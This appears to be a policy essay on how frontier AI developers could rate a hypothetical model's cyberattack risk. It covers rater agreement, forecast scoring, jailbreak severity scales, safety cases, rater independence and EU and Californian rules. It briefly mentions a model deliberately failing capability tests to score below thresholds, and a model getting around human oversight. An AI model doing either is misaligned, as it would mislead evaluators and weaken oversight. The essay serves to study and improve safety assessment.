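Raters using the HCR-20 mostly reach agreement figures in the 0.70s and 0.80s, though with other statistics. This kappa treats a 0 and a 2 as no further apart than a 1 and a 2, so a weighted version would suit these ratings better. Nine factors for one model are also too few for a reliable figure, so a developer should calculate agreement across several models. Even a rough figure helps in finding faults in the list. Factor 9 was the only one on which all three raters differed, and its definition clearly needs to specify what to compare the model with.

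C also rated three factors lower than both of the others did. That may be a coincidence or an honest difference of opinion, but if the company's own raters give lower ratings on model after model, that would start to suggest the allegiance that Murrie and colleagues found among forensic experts.

### Scoring the raters later

Nobody will directly observe whether Heron would have doubled the gang's success rate, because the developer added safeguards. Raters should therefore also make forecasts that can be checked. For example, they could forecast whether, within six months, testers with better tools will get Heron to complete at least 10% of its attacks on the simulated network. The testers would use a version without safeguards, so the safeguards would not affect the result.

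A standard measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

| Rater | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| C | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Lower scores are better, and raters get the lowest average in the long run by stating the probabilities they really believe. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so a rater whose average is higher than that contributes nothing.

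A single forecast is very little evidence of a rater's skill. Ten forecasts on each of eight models would give every rater 80 scores, although forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together. That would be far less evidence than forensic psychologists have about violence, but more than anyone now has about the people who classify frontier models. A good record of forecasting test results would still be only indirect evidence that a rater can judge the danger of real attacks.

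### Scores that judgement may raise but not lower

Developers don't have to choose between raters and rules. One mixed design lets a score trigger safeguards automatically and lets people add to them but never remove them. Anthropic has drafted a scale of this kind for cyber jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards against hacking. It gives each jailbreak a score on four axes:

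- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the scoring stops at 0. Reviewers can raise the level but cannot lower it. They might raise it because no fix is likely soon, for example, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

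In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of a similar scale. Its four factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the scale on different jailbreaks and has asked for comments until 21 December 2026. Both scales grade jailbreaks rather than models, but the one-way rule in Anthropic's draft would work for models too.

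The rule protects against a company explaining away a bad result. If Heron had completed 12% of its attacks instead of 6%, the rule would have required the safeguards, and C could not have avoided them by pointing to a rival's model. Overrides have a poor record in forensic work. A one-way rule does not make them more accurate, but it means a mistaken override can only add unnecessary safeguards.

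However, the automatic trigger has to be a test that a model can pass only if it is probably dangerous. Using a rule-out test as the trigger would impose safeguards on nearly every new model.

### Judgement only in the grey zone

With two cut-offs, a developer needs raters only for scores that fall between them. Anthropic's two long virology tasks already work roughly like this. For the simulated network, a developer might clear models that complete less than 1% of attacks and add safeguards for those that complete more than 10%. Raters would then judge Heron, which completed 6%.

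This design answers much of the objection about cost, because most smaller models would never reach the raters. It also limits discretion to cases where the score is inconclusive. The Forum describes a similar sequence, in which a developer moves from a relative assessment to a bottleneck assessment and then to a threat simulation only if the cheaper method cannot settle the matter.

The rule would miss a model that testers elicited badly or that failed on purpose, because the model would score below the grey zone and no rater would read its transcripts. The developer could get some idea of how often this happens by sending a random one in five of the cleared models to the raters. Saturation is also a problem, because once every new model scores above the upper cut-off, the grey zone is empty and all of them get safeguards.

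### A fixed formula for expert ratings

In the third design, people rate the evidence but a formula combines their ratings, as Meehl recommended. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* already uses this design to grade companies rather than models. It gives each company a percentage on many criteria, with quotations and reasons, and then applies fixed weights. One company got 10% on whether it uses and publishes risk models for all the risks it has identified, because its framework mentioned calculating probabilities but did not describe step by step how harm could occur. That criterion carries 40% of the weight for risk modelling, so it contributed 4 percentage points to the company's risk modelling score, which was 4% in total. A reader who thinks 10% is too harsh can change it and recalculate the total.

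For Heron, the simplest formula is the median of the three first answers, which is 20%. This leaves out the discussion, so a persuasive or senior person can't use it to sway the result. It also leaves out any facts raised there, including A's point about the long runs. A company could instead let raters revise their answers after the discussion and then take the median, as in the worked case. Publishing both medians would show readers how much the discussion changed the result.

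A formula could also combine the ten factor ratings into a probability, but setting its weights would require data on outcomes, which nobody has. Until that data exists, equal weights would be as good as any others, and a factor such as technical knowledge would count as much as the step at which attackers fail. If C rates every factor too low, the sum will also be too low.

### Safety cases

SPJ also resembles the safety case, which safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes them from companies' safety frameworks, which are policies for the whole organisation. A safety case concerns a single system and can explain how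 the developer followed the framework, including the parts that depend on judgement. The paper also argues that writing out the argument is a good way to test it.

OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to make theirs as rigorous as aviation's, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

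A safety case argues for a conclusion, and its author usually works for the company that wants to release the system. The author can leave out an awkward fact without lying. Raters with a fixed list have to record a high rating on factor 6, or the lack of any trial with people, whether or not it helps the company. But the ten factors concern only what Heron could do without safeguards. A safety case would also have to show that the safeguards work, that the weights are hard to steal and that someone monitors for misuse. The two methods work well together if the raters' probability is one piece of evidence in the case and the people writing the case cannot change it.

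### Who chooses the raters?

A developer that selects, pays and overrules the raters can get the answer it wants from any procedure. Most developers already separate the people who assess a model from those who build it, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some also separate the assessors from those who make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, and senior leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. This makes it clear who is responsible, but all the recommendations come from inside the company.

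Using the median limits the effect of a single extreme answer. If C had answered 0% instead of 8%, the median of the first answers would still have been 20%. But if the developer had supplied two of the three raters and both had answered 8%, the median would have been 8%, and Heron would have been released with ordinary protections. Most of the raters should therefore come from outside the developer, and the developer should not be able to replace a rater because it disliked their answer.

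Outsiders also need some power over the result. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he describes developers who listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and make no promise to act on findings. Under the procedure used for Heron, the outside raters' answers count directly towards the median. The company can still refuse to add the safeguards, but it would be overriding a written result.

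In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment. Embedded evaluators could read internal transcripts and question staff, so they would be much better informed than a reviewer who receives a finished report. But they might come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, so it would be sensible to rotate them between companies.

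An auditor, unlike a rater, checks whether the company followed its own procedure. For Heron, an auditor would confirm that the raters answered before they talked to each other, that nobody changed the question after the tests, and that the company published the true median. This requires less technical knowledge than rating a model, so auditors may be easier to find. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for external auditors, but no court can enforce it.

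An audit is easier when all companies use the same procedure. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could maintain a common list of factors, train raters and collect their forecasts from all three companies, which would build a record of 80 forecasts much sooner. However, it would be helping to judge its own founders' models.

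### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter define tiers of risk in advance, estimate the probability and severity of harm in numbers or words, and leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They also send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office and arrange for independent evaluators to test it. They can skip this independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

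California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they assess whether a model has reached them and how they use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which third parties were involved. The law does not require an audit or prescribe a method of assessment.

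OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document for both the Californian and European laws, and it uses the term "systemic risks" for the catastrophic risks of the first and the systemic risks of the second. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses internally, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

A developer could follow either set of rules with a plain cut-off, a staff survey or SPJ. The European code is closer to the procedure used for Heron, because it calls for probability estimates and outside evaluators. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and only in summary. Heron's developer could probably comply with SB 53 by reporting a probability of 20% and that two outside experts were involved, without revealing that the first answers had ranged from 8% to 40%.
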